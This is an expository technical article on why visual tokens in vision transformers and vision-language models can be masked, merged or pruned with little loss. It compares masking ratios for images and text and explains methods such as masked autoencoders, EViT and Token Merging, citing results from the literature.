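# Redundancy of visual tokens: evidence from masking, merging and pruning

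## How images and text become tokens, and what redundancy means

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. In text, a token represents a word or part of a word. Since about 2020, transformers have handled images in much the same way. A program cuts the image into small squares, and each square, or small group of squares, becomes one vector, called a visual token. A high-resolution photograph can take up as much of a model's input as several pages of prose, yet on many tasks one can hide, merge or delete most of its tokens with little loss of accuracy. This is less often true of text.

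The usual explanation for these results is that images are redundant. Whether it is right depends on how the tokens are made, how a network moves information between them, and what "redundant" means, since researchers use the word in several senses.

### Patches and word pieces

The standard recipe for images comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who wanted to apply an ordinary text transformer to pictures with as few changes as possible. Their network, the vision transformer, divides an image of H by W pixels into square patches that do not overlap, each P pixels on a side. The number of patches is

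$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, in patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. A colour patch of that size holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (1,024 entries in the "Large" version) and adds another learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training these position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. The network has to learn from data that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

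For a fixed patch size, the number of image tokens depends only on the number of pixels. A patch of clear sky gets one token, and so does a patch full of small print. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples the number of tokens.

Text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) built such a vocabulary with byte pair encoding, originally a method of data compression. The procedure starts with single characters, counts all neighbouring pairs in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. After tens of thousands of rounds, common words have become single symbols, while rare words remain split. From the toy dictionary "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the procedure learns the pieces "low" and "er", so it can write the unseen word "lower"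 as two tokens. BERT, a text model from Google introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), uses a related scheme called WordPiece with a vocabulary of 30,000. In an example from *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022), WordPiece leaves the common words in a phrase whole and splits "lossless" into "loss" and "less".

So the two kinds of token are not quite comparable. Word pieces are the output of a compression algorithm, which has squeezed out some of the repetition in the text before the network begins its work. The patch grid does nothing of the kind. When 196 patches turn out to be more dispensable than 196 word pieces, part of the difference may lie in how the two signals were cut up, and not in vision and language as such. (Some newer models do compress their visual tokens during training.)

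### The parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that receives visual tokens alongside text tokens. Much of the research on removing visual tokens uses the open-source LLaVA models, which have a simple design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, which has three parts. The image encoder, CLIP, is a vision transformer that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The projector, a small two-layer network, converts each vector from the encoder into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, takes the visual and text tokens as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

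*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), which adapts LLaVA-1.5 to pairs of images, uses this encoder to split each 336-by-336-pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 visual tokens per image.

The successor, LLaVA-NeXT, accepts four times as many pixels, up to 672 by 672, according to the project's announcement, LLaVA (2024). Since the encoder cannot take in an image of that size, the model cuts it into tiles of 336 by 336, encodes each tile separately, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture. For a grid of a by b tiles with T tokens per tile, a later technical post by the same project, LLaVA (2024), puts the total at

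$$L = (a \times b + 1) \times T$$

A two-by-two grid gives 5 × 576 = 2,880 visual tokens. Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* that a typical question about the picture has far fewer tokens.

The design therefore repeats some information, since every region of the picture enters the model twice, at two scales. The shrunken copy does seem to help. When Liu and colleagues tested it in an earlier high-resolution variant of LLaVA-1.5, it raised the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, from 31.9 to 35.1.

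Most of the computation on these tokens happens in the language model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, the encoder has about 304 million parameters, the projector 21 million and the language model 6.74 billion. Engineers therefore want to remove visual tokens before the language model processes them, or soon after it starts.

### Attention, causal order and attention sinks

Inside a transformer, tokens exchange information through attention. From each token a layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write the operation as

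$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the softmax is the function that makes the weights sum to one and $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The weight that one token gives another is its attention score. A layer runs several such operations, or heads, side by side. Because every token compares itself with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence: five times as many tokens mean twenty-five times as many pairs.

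In an image encoder, a token can attend to tokens both before and after it. A language model that generates text uses causal attention, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this restriction, the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. The visual tokens usually come before the question, so they cannot attend to it, but the question's tokens can attend to all of them.

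Because of these two patterns of attention, a visual token can represent more than its own patch. By the time the language model receives the token for the top left corner, the encoder may already have added information from every other patch in the same tile. Deleting the token removes its vector but may not remove what the network has computed about that corner.

Some tokens attract a large share of attention although they carry little content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named them attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found that Llama-2-13B, a text model, failed on a long book when its memory held only the most recent 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. Replacing four of those tokens with the first four tokens of the book lowered it to 5.40. Using four line breaks in the same position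 instead gave 5.60, so the position of these tokens mattered much more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues suggest that, because attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, the surplus goes to the opening tokens, which all later tokens can attend to. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes that sinks are useful because they limit how far tokens mix with one another.

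Attention sinks also occur in images. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), locates them on background patches with little information, in both vision transformers and vision-language models. The sinks themselves may not be empty, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a sink can hold information about the input as a whole. Either way, a high attention score is weak evidence that a patch shows something important.

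### Masking, merging and pruning

Masking is used during training. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues hid a random 75% of each image's patches, compared with 15% of word pieces in BERT. Their encoder processed only the visible patches, and a small second network predicted the pixels of the missing ones. After this pre-training, they discarded the second network and gave the encoder complete images.

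Researchers usually apply token merging and token pruning to a trained model, often without retraining it. Merging combines similar tokens into one, typically by averaging them, so later layers process fewer vectors but keep some information from each original token. Pruning deletes tokens. If a network trained only on complete images still answers well after pruning, that is in one way more surprising than success at a masking task, because its training did not prepare it for missing tokens.

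The effect of pruning depends on the pruning ratio R, which is the share of visual tokens deleted, and the pruning layer K, after which they are deleted. FastV, a well-known method that ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive, prunes after layer 2 of the language model, so other tokens can use information from the deleted ones during the first two layers. At K=0, the deleted tokens never enter the language model. The same R is therefore a much more severe test of redundancy at K=0 than at K=20.

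### Three claims in one word

A token is predictable if its content follows from its neighbours. He and colleagues write that images have "heavy spatial redundancy" in this sense, since a missing patch can be filled in from the patches around it with little understanding of the objects in the scene. They make this claim about images without reference to any task. Predictability also depends on which patches remain. Two identical patches of sky predict each other, but if both are removed along with everything near them, there is nothing nearby to predict them from. A plausible prediction can also be wrong, and some of the reconstructions that He and colleagues show make sense but differ from the original picture. Such a difference is harmless in a lawn, but a missing house number may be reconstructed as a different number.

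**A token is unneeded if a given task can do without it.** A bird in the corner of a photograph may be unpredictable but still irrelevant to a question about the colour of a car. Whether a token is unneeded therefore depends on the question. LLaVA trained a small vision-language model with all its visual tokens, and again with about a quarter as many, made by pooling neighbouring tokens. The score fell from 85.4 to 85.0 on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in the image, and from 58.8 to 46.9 on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents.

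Wen and colleagues put the difference between the two claims in terms of mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. Let X be all the visual tokens, X′ the retained ones and Y the correct answer. A method that goes by predictability tries to keep I(X;X′) high, so that the retained tokens reveal as much as possible about the full set. A method that goes by the task asks only for

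$$I(X';Y) \geq I(X;Y) - \epsilon$$

that is, for a loss of at most ε in what the tokens reveal about the answer. If the retained tokens determined the deleted ones completely, no task could suffer in principle. In practice the model must also be capable of working out what is missing, and the inequality does not guarantee that.

Wen and colleagues also tried mixing the two criteria, importance to the task and redundancy, on LLaVA-1.5, keeping 144 of its 576 visual tokens. Selecting only by attention, their stand-in for importance, scored 71.8 on POPE. Selecting only by a similarity measure, their stand-in for redundancy, scored 82.8, not far below the full model's 85.9. So the two criteria select different tokens, and the choice can matter a good deal. They also conclude that importance matters more for tasks that rely on knowledge, but the evidence for this is weak, because all the mixtures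 scored between 64.8 and 65.7 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Their measure of redundancy is also crude, since it compares each visual token only with the last token in the sequence and not with its neighbours.

**A token is spent if the model no longer needs it after a certain layer.** This claim applies to one model at one depth. For example, if the question is about the colour of a car door, the door's token may be essential in the early layers, until the question's tokens have absorbed the colour information, and unnecessary afterwards. Alternatively, the later layers may not use visual tokens for this kind of question, whatever the earlier layers did with them. Removing the token late gives the same result in both cases.

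Each kind of experiment tests a different one of these claims. Masked pre-training gives indirect evidence about predictability, because it is usually judged by how well the encoder later performs on other tasks, not by how accurately it restored the pixels. Merging inside an image encoder mostly tests need. If the network still identifies the object in a photograph after merging, that task did not require a separate vector for every patch. Pruning inside a language model tests whether tokens are spent by layer K, meaning that later layers can do without them, and it tests need only as K approaches zero. For example, a model that keeps its full accuracy when every visual token is removed after layer 20 may still have depended on all of them in layer 5.

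## Masked pre-training: why images are masked at 75% and text was masked at 15%

BERT was trained on text with 15% of the word pieces hidden. Three years later, the masked autoencoder was trained on images with 75% of the patches hidden, and it did worse when the masking ratio was low. In experiments that vary the ratio, the best value changes with the shape of the mask, the length of training and the task used for testing. These experiments therefore only partly support treating the gap between 15% and 75% as a measure of how redundant images are, as later papers often do.

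### One training step of a masked autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that converts an input into an internal representation, then reconstructs the input from it. A masked autoencoder does this from only part of the input. The implementation by He and colleagues takes the 196 tokens of a 224-by-224-pixel image, with position vectors already added, shuffles them and removes the last 147. The remaining 49 go through the encoder, a vision transformer with 24 layers in the "Large" version. No placeholders replace the removed tokens, so the encoder processes a quarter of the usual number.

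Next the program appends 147 copies of a mask token, a single learned vector that marks a missing patch, and puts all 196 tokens back in their original order. It adds position vectors again, since otherwise the mask tokens would be identical and the network could not tell which part of the picture each one stands for. A smaller transformer of 8 layers, the decoder, processes the full set and outputs 768 numbers per patch, its prediction of the pixel values. The loss is the mean squared error over the set M of hidden patches:

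$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{768\,|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the true pixels of patch i and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones. Counting the visible patches as well lowered later accuracy by about half a point. Each time an image comes up again, the program draws a new random mask.

BERT, by contrast, passes its mask tokens through the encoder. When He and colleagues tried this with images, training took 3.3 times as much computation and the encoder performed worse. They attribute the worse performance to a mismatch between training, where three-quarters of the encoder's input is mask tokens, and use on complete images, which have none.

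They evaluated the encoders in two ways on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In linear probing, the encoder is frozen and only a linear classifier on top of it is trained on the labels. In fine-tuning, the whole encoder is trained further on labelled images, which can make up for a lot that pre-training missed.

### The argument from information density

Kaiming He and colleagues argue that language packs a lot of meaning into few words, so predicting even a handful of missing words takes some understanding of the sentence. Images are more redundant. If only a few patches are missing, a network can fill them in well by continuing nearby lines and textures, and it learns little about objects. Hiding most of the image removes this shortcut.

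"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" points to a second difference, in the output. BERT predicts words, which carry meaning, whereas the masked autoencoder predicts pixels, which are further from what a classifier needs. The decoder therefore matters more for images. Linear probing accuracy was 65.5% with a one-layer decoder and 73.5% with an eight-layer one, presumably because a deeper decoder can handle pixel reconstruction and leave the encoder's output more abstract.

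The masking ratio affects linear probing much more than fine-tuning. Linear probing accuracy rose from 54.6% at the lowest ratio tested to 73.5% at a ratio of 75%. Fine-tuning accuracy hardly changed between ratios of 40% and 80%, and at every ratio it was above the 82.5% of a network trained from scratch. The reason to prefer 75% to a ratio like 40% is therefore mainly linear probing accuracy, along with speed, since more masking means less computation.

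The layout of the mask mattered too:

| Layout of hidden patches | Masking ratio | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| Large blocks | 50% | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Large blocks | 75% | 82.8 | 63.9 |
| Regular grid, one patch in four visible | 75% | 84.0 | 66.0 |

In the grid layout, every hidden patch touches a visible one, at least at a corner. The network reconstructed these images more sharply than randomly masked ones but learned less useful features for recognition. This is the best evidence in the paper for local redundancy. A patch can largely be predicted from its neighbours, and a network that can rely on them has less need to learn about objects. Large blocks at 75% had the opposite problem. The training error was higher, the reconstructions were blurrier, and linear probing accuracy was the lowest of the four settings.

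All three layouts hide 75% of the image, so the share hidden does not alone determine how hard the task is. Difficulty seems to depend on how far a hidden patch is from the nearest visible one. Random masking needs a high ratio to put many hidden patches far from visible ones. When 147 of 196 patches are hidden at random, about three in ten hidden patches away from the image's edge have no visible patch on any of their four sides. At a ratio of 15%, fewer than one in a thousand do.

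### Larger patches, video and other signals

*SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested the role of distance more directly by varying the size of the masked squares separately from the masking ratio. Its method resembles the masked autoencoder, except that the mask tokens go through the encoder and a single linear layer predicts the pixels. With squares 8 pixels wide, fine-tuning accuracy rose from 82.0% at a ratio of 40% to 82.4% at 80%. With squares 32 pixels wide, it peaked at 83.0% at a ratio of 50% and was still 82.7% at 10%. When the squares are large, masking a tenth of an image, a smaller share than BERT masks of a sentence, can work nearly as well as masking half.

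Xie and colleagues summarise their results by the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. The best scores came at distances of roughly 10 to 20 pixels, whatever combination of patch size and masking ratio produced them. The differences were small, with scores for all random masks between 81.9% and 83.0%, but the pattern also held for object detection and for labelling the regions of a scene. The 75% figure therefore applies to 16-pixel patches hidden at random, not to images in general.

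Consecutive video frames are often nearly identical, so if redundancy determines the best masking ratio, that ratio should be higher for video than for single images. *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022) reports that it is, with the best results at 90%. Tong, Song and colleagues (2022) found the same in *VideoMAE*, where each token covers 16 by 16 pixels in two successive frames. On Something-Something V2, a set of short clips in which the motion defines the action, raising the ratio from 75% to 90% increased accuracy from 68.0% to 69.6%.

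The layout of the mask had a larger effect than the ratio here. Tong and colleagues hid the same positions in every frame (tube masking) so that the network could not copy a motionless object from the next frame. Random masking at 90% reached 68.3%. Hiding 14 of the 16 frames completely, a similar ratio of 87.5%, reached 61.5%.

The best masking ratio varies across other kinds of data. For recordings from fibre-optic cables used as vibration sensors, *A cross-modal pre-training framework with video data for improving performance and generalization* (2025) reports a best ratio of 50% for two-dimensional data and 90% when frequency is added as a third dimension, and attributes the increase to greater redundancy. *WaveMAE* (2025) tested ratios of 60%, 75% and 90% on satellite images and found 75% the most consistent. *ICHOR* (2026), which covers maps of blood flow in the brain, reports a best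 ratio of 50%. An encoder trained at that ratio scored 78.9 at separating cognitively impaired patients with amyloid deposits from healthy people without them, compared with 71.9 at a ratio of 75% (chance is 50).

Whether a high or low masking ratio works better can also depend on what the encoder is used for. *Masked Autoencoder Pretraining on Strong-Lensing Images for Joint Dark-Matter Model Classification* (2025) pre-trained encoders on images of distant galaxies whose light is bent by gravity. Masking 90% gave the best results for classifying the images by type of dark matter, but results for sharpening them got steadily worse as the ratio rose. The images were the same for both tasks, so their redundancy alone cannot explain the difference.

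### BERT's 15% and its revision

Of the 15% of word pieces that BERT has to predict, 80% become mask tokens, 10% become random word pieces and 10% stay as they are. This "80-10-10" rule was a precaution against the mismatch that He and colleagues later avoided by keeping mask tokens out of the encoder. The 15% was a compromise, because more masking might leave too little context to learn from and less would give the network too few predictions to make per sentence. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) write in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that many later text encoders adopted the number without testing it.

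They tested it by pre-training networks of 354 million parameters at several ratios and fine-tuning them on standard language tasks:

| Masking ratio | Perplexity on hidden tokens | MNLI | QNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.7 | 84.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 69.4 | 84.5 | 91.6 | 89.8 |
| 80% | 1,141.4 | 80.8 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| No pre-training | – | 61.5 | 60.9 | 10.8 |

MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, QNLI whether it can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question, and SQuAD whether it can find the answer. A masking ratio of 40% was at least as good as 15% on all three. At 80%, perplexity was above 1,000, which means that the network was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among a thousand equally likely word pieces and could not restore the text. It still kept more than 95% of the performance reached at 15%. A masking ratio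 can therefore be useful in training even when the network cannot predict the hidden part.

To find out why more masking helped, Wettig and colleagues separately varied how much of the text was hidden and how many tokens the network predicted, which the masking ratio normally sets together. With 40% of the text hidden, halving the number of predictions lowered the MNLI score from 84.5 to 83.7. Keeping predictions at 40% but hiding only 5% of the text at a time raised the score from 84.5 to 86.9, though this takes more compute because the network has to process every sentence eight times with different words hidden. Hiding more context therefore hurts learning, and a high masking ratio helps because the network learns from more predictions in each pass.

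In their tests, the best masking ratio also rose with model size, from 15% at 51 million parameters to 20% at 124 million and 40% at 354 million. The 80-10-10 rule did slightly worse on most tasks than using mask tokens throughout.

If high ratios mainly save time, their advantage should shrink when training is long enough. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained text encoders until their scores stopped improving, on one trillion tokens at the high ratios and five trillion at the lowest. They then tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI and QNLI, and on BEIR, which measures how well a model finds relevant documents. For the smallest of their three model sizes, 150 million parameters, the results were:

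| Test | 6% masked | 15% masked | 30% masked | 50% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| BEIR | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 |

Scores on the two tests are best at opposite ends of the range. The trends were the same at 380 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so the best ratio on GLUE did not rise with model size, contrary to the earlier finding. Park and colleagues attribute that finding to short training, which makes a ratio look better than it is if models learn quickly with it. They also came close to or matched the best score on each test, with 89.4 and 45.1, by mixing texts masked at 5% and at 50% in the same batch and giving each ratio its own output layer.

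Among other recent text encoders, *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025), which is built for medical text, masks 30% of tokens, as does one of the models in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026). In comparisons that start at 20%, lower ratios tend to do better. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), a model of 210 million parameters averaged 51.7 on question answering at 20% and 48.7 at 50%, although one of the three tests averaged was very noisy. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026), BERT's average on GLUE fell from 67.4 at 20% to 59.9 at 65%.

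Sometimes the reason for changing the ratio is simply that the text is short. *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language* (2021) examines models trained on images with captions of about seven tokens. When 15% of tokens are masked, a third of these captions have no masked token, so the model learns nothing from their words. Always masking exactly one word raised accuracy on NLVR2, a test of statements about pairs of photographs, from 58.6% to 61.3%.

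Masked diffusion language models have no fixed masking ratio. They generate text by filling in a sequence of mask tokens over several steps, so their training has to cover every ratio from 0 to 100%. Dong, Wang and Kluger (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations*, tested this schedule as pre-training for classification and found that it lowered scores by about a point for both text and images. A text encoder of 125 million parameters scored 80.3 on MNLI, compared with 81.5 at a fixed 15%, and an image encoder scored 81.0% on ImageNet, compared with 82.0% at a fixed 75%. Varying the ratio within a narrower range, 15–40% for text and 60–90% for images, did at least as well as the fixed ratios.

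### Theories of the best ratio

Hiding part of the input matters a great deal. When Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *How Mask Matters*, trained an autoencoder on complete images, its linear-probing accuracy on a 100-category subset of ImageNet was 17.4%, compared with 61.2% with masking. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, offer an explanation based on a simplified case. Each input is a list of numbers, every one of which combines a factor shared by the whole list with noise of its own, and the noise is stronger in some places than in others. A linear autoencoder has to pick one direction r in which to summarise the data. If Σ is the matrix of covariances between the numbers, the part of the training objective that rewards a direction is

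$$r^{\top}\Sigma\, r \;\text{ without masking,} \qquad \rho(1-\rho)\; r^{\top}(\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}\,\Sigma)\, r \;\text{ with masking ratio } \rho$$

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each number. Without masking, the network lowers its reconstruction error by recording whichever numbers vary most, even if they are pure noise. With masking, this doesn't help, because the visible numbers can't predict the noise in a hidden one, so the network benefits only from learning what the numbers have in common. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that, when the noise is uneven enough, the masked network finds the shared factor that the unmasked one misses.

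Masked training therefore depends on redundancy, in the sense of predictability, and a model would learn nothing from an image whose patches were all independent, whatever the masking ratio. The factor ρ(1−ρ) is zero when no patches are masked, because there is nothing to predict, and when all of them are masked, because no visible patches are left to predict from. It is largest at one half, but other parts of the objective also depend on ρ, so one half is not necessarily the best ratio.

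Zhang and colleagues address the ratio itself. Suppose that the visible patches of two different photographs each show part of a car, and that the hidden patches of both look the same. The network has to produce the same output from both inputs, so training pushes its responses to them together. In contrastive learning, the other main way to train on unlabelled images, researchers choose such pairs deliberately, usually two altered copies of one picture. Here the mask creates them by accident. The formal result is a lower bound on the reconstruction loss:

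$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MAE}} \;\geq\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_1)^{\top} h(x_1^{+})\big] - \varepsilon + \text{const}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_1^{+}$ are two visible parts that share a hidden part, h is the network's output, and ε is the error the network would make on plain reconstruction. A low loss requires the outputs for such pairs to be similar.

More masking creates more of these pairs, because fragments of two different cars, such as a wheel from each, resemble each other more than the whole photographs do. This helps as long as both fragments in a pair come from the same category. Fragments of a car are hard to recognize at 95% masking, and the pairs start to mix categories. Zhang and colleagues measured the pixel distance between images of the same category relative to the distance between images of different categories. This relative distance was lowest at a masking ratio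 of 0.7, close to the 0.75 used in practice.

The match is suggestive, but it is a single number, and raw pixel distance is a crude measure of whether two fragments are alike. The guarantee about classification also applies to a modified loss with an extra term rather than the original. If the account is right, the best masking ratio should depend on the categories, so distinguishing two car models should tolerate less masking than distinguishing cars from birds.

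Dong and colleagues find a similar dependence by treating the prediction of each hidden value as a linear regression. Raising the masking ratio p gives the regression more examples, because each value serves as a target more often, but leaves only a fraction 1−p of the inputs visible. The best ratio depends on the size of the model and on which features the later task uses. In their experiments on photographs of faces, the best ratio was 60%, 70% or 80% for three convolutional networks of increasing width. All three networks used the same photographs, so redundancy in the images cannot account for the difference. Given what Park and colleagues found for text, it is uncertain whether the effect of model size would persist with much longer training.

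### Hiding patches in training and in use

*Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2022) masks both images and text in one training set-up, called FLIP. Like CLIP, FLIP trains an image encoder by matching pictures with their captions, but it drops the masked patches. The network never reconstructs anything, so whether it could predict the missing pixels doesn't matter.

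Li and colleagues measured how often the trained model assigned ImageNet photographs to the right category by comparing them with written category names. Accuracy was 68.6% without masking, 69.6% with half the patches dropped and 68.2% with three quarters dropped. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of masking, because dropping patches frees memory, which the researchers used to compare more pictures and captions at a time. When they kept the number of pictures and captions constant, dropping half the patches left accuracy almost unchanged at 68.5%, but dropping three quarters lowered it to 65.8%.

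Dropping half of the caption tokens at random, while keeping image masking at 75%, lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 66.0%. The paper interprets this as a sign that text is denser than images. Short captions were padded with empty tokens to a length of 32, and when the padding was dropped first, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. This smaller drop is weak evidence about the redundancy of words, because fewer real words were removed. The comparison with images is also uneven, because a caption has at most 32 tokens and an image has 196.

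Li and colleagues also masked patches when testing the trained models. The model trained with 75% of patches masked scored 68.2% on complete images and 60.9% with 75% masked. The model trained at 50% scored 69.6% on complete images and 66.4% with 50% masked. Some of the loss may come from relying on a single random selection of patches, so they combined several masked views that together covered the whole image. This raised the 75% model's score to 65.1%, three points below its score on complete images.

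A network that had never received more than a quarter of an image's patches in training thus made good use of the rest as soon as they were available. The best masking ratio is the one that trains a given network most effectively for a given budget and test. It does not measure how many tokens the trained network can lose. He and colleagues hid 147 of 196 patches during pre-training, but their encoder received all 196 when it reached 84.9% on ImageNet.

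## Merging and dropping patches inside the image encoder

A vision transformer accepts any number of tokens, so researchers can delete or merge some of them partway through the network, without changing its weights, to test how many a trained encoder can lose. The encoder can often lose more than half its tokens and still name the main object in a photograph. Counting objects, outlining them and measuring a scene in three dimensions are harder, and the choice of which tokens to merge matters a good deal for these tasks.

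### Classifiers that lose patches

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, tested image classifiers on ImageNet photographs with random patches blacked out. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, classifies 79.8% of intact photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 70% with half the patches black and about 60% with 80% of them black. ResNet50, a convolutional network of about the same size, fell to 0.1% with half the patches black, which is chance level for 1,000 categories.

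The encoder still processes 196 tokens for these images because the experiment changes pixels without removing tokens. It therefore tests the effect of missing content rather than of a shorter input. The convolutional network's collapse may also be partly due to the black squares, which add sharp edges to the picture. The transformer's later layers gave most of their attention to the visible patches.

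Deleting tokens also saves computation. Liang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Patches are What You Need*, ranked the tokens of DeiT-S by the attention they receive from the class token, an extra token whose final vector determines the predicted category. They deleted the lowest-ranked tokens at layers 4, 7 and 10 of the network's 12, first in a finished model and then in models trained with the deletion in place:

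| Share kept at each of the three layers | Patches left at the end | Accuracy without retraining (%) | Accuracy with training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 196 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| 90% | about 143 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| 70% | about 67 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| 50% | about 25 | 73.8 | 78.4 |

In the last row, training reduces the accuracy loss from 6.0 points to 1.4. Most of the damage to the finished model therefore came from its not having been trained with missing tokens, rather than from the missing information. Liang and colleagues' full method, EViT, averages the low-ranked tokens into a single token instead of discarding them. Compared with discarding, this changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points in either direction, so the deleted tokens apparently held little that the classifier could still use. By layer 4 every token has already exchanged information with all the others, which Liang and colleagues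 give as a reason why deletion works.

The computation saved by reducing the number of tokens can also be used to process larger images. DeiT-S reached 81.0% accuracy on images 288 pixels wide when it kept 60% of the tokens at each reduction step, compared with 79.8% for the original model at about the same computation. Using a finer grid of patches in the early layers improved accuracy more than keeping every patch to the end.

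*DynamicViT* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) trained a small added network to decide which tokens to drop. The network removed 66% of them in three steps, and DeiT-S's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.3%. At the same amount of computation, ranking tokens by the class token's attention gave 78.1%, only slightly better than the 77.5% from dropping them at random. Dropping tokens by a rule that ignored the image's content gave 73.4%, although the learned network also tended to keep the middle of the picture, where ImageNet photographs usually have their subject.

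### How Token Merging works

Bolya, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Token Merging*, combined similar tokens instead of deleting any. Their method, ToMe, became the starting point for most later work on merging. It reduces the number of tokens by a fixed amount r in every layer, just after attention:

1. Split the tokens into two sets, A and B, by assigning them alternately.
2. Link each token in A to the most similar token in B. Similarity here is the cosine between the two tokens' attention keys, averaged over the heads.
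3. Keep the r strongest links.
4. Merge the linked tokens by averaging them, weighting each by the number of patches it already represents.
5. Join the two sets again and continue with the rest of the layer.

The keys are a natural choice because attention already uses them to compare tokens. Comparing the full token vectors instead gave slightly lower accuracy. Splitting the tokens into two sets avoids comparing every pair. Each token in A has only one link, so the program can do all the merges at once.

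Take six patches from a photograph of a house: 1, 2 and 3 show sky, 4 and 5 show roof, and 6 shows a tree. Set A contains tokens 1, 3 and 5, and set B contains 2, 4 and 6. Suppose the similarities are:

| | Token 2 (sky) | Token 4 (roof) | Token 6 (tree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (sky) | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Token 3 (sky) | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Token 5 (roof) | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Tokens 1 and 3 both link to 2, and token 5 links to 4. With r = 2, only the two sky links are kept, so tokens 1, 2 and 3 merge into one sky token of size 3. Four tokens remain, in the order 5, sky, 4, 6.

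The next layer splits these four tokens again. Alternating assignment puts both roof tokens in set A, where they cannot merge with each other. If both resemble the tree more than the sky, both link to the tree token. ToMe merges r tokens per layer whether or not any are alike, and r is still 2, so both roof tokens merge into the tree token, leaving one token for the sky and one for everything else.

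Merging also distorts attention. Suppose a later token attends equally to all six original patches, so that the sky receives half of its attention. After the first merge the sky is one token out of four, and its share drops to a quarter. ToMe corrects this by adding the logarithm of each token's size s to the scores:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + \log s\right)$$

The softmax raises e to the power of each score, and $e^{x + \log s} = s\,e^{x}$, so a token of size 3 gets three times the weight. The sky's share becomes 3/(3+1+1+1), or one half again. This correction raised the accuracy of one conventionally trained ViT-L, the "Large" vision transformer, from 82.2% to 83.5%. It lowered a masked autoencoder's accuracy from 84.3% to 83.8%, unless the network also trained with merging. Bolya and colleagues suggest that masked autoencoders do not need the correction because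 they already trained with most tokens missing.

If merging removes r tokens per layer, a sequence of N tokens shrinks to N − rL after L layers. ViT-L has 24 layers and starts with 197 tokens, 196 patches and the class token. With r = 8, it ends with 197 − 192 = 5 tokens, a 98% reduction in patch tokens. The speed-up is only about twofold because the tokens are removed gradually. The first layer's attention still covers all 197 tokens, and the average over all layers is about 100.

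### Speed and accuracy

ToMe was most successful on large models with high-resolution images. All the results in this table come from models that never trained with merging:

| Model and image width | r | Accuracy without merging (%) | Accuracy with merging (%) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H, 518 pixels | 40 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 2.1× |
| ViT-L, 512 pixels | 40 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 2.1× |
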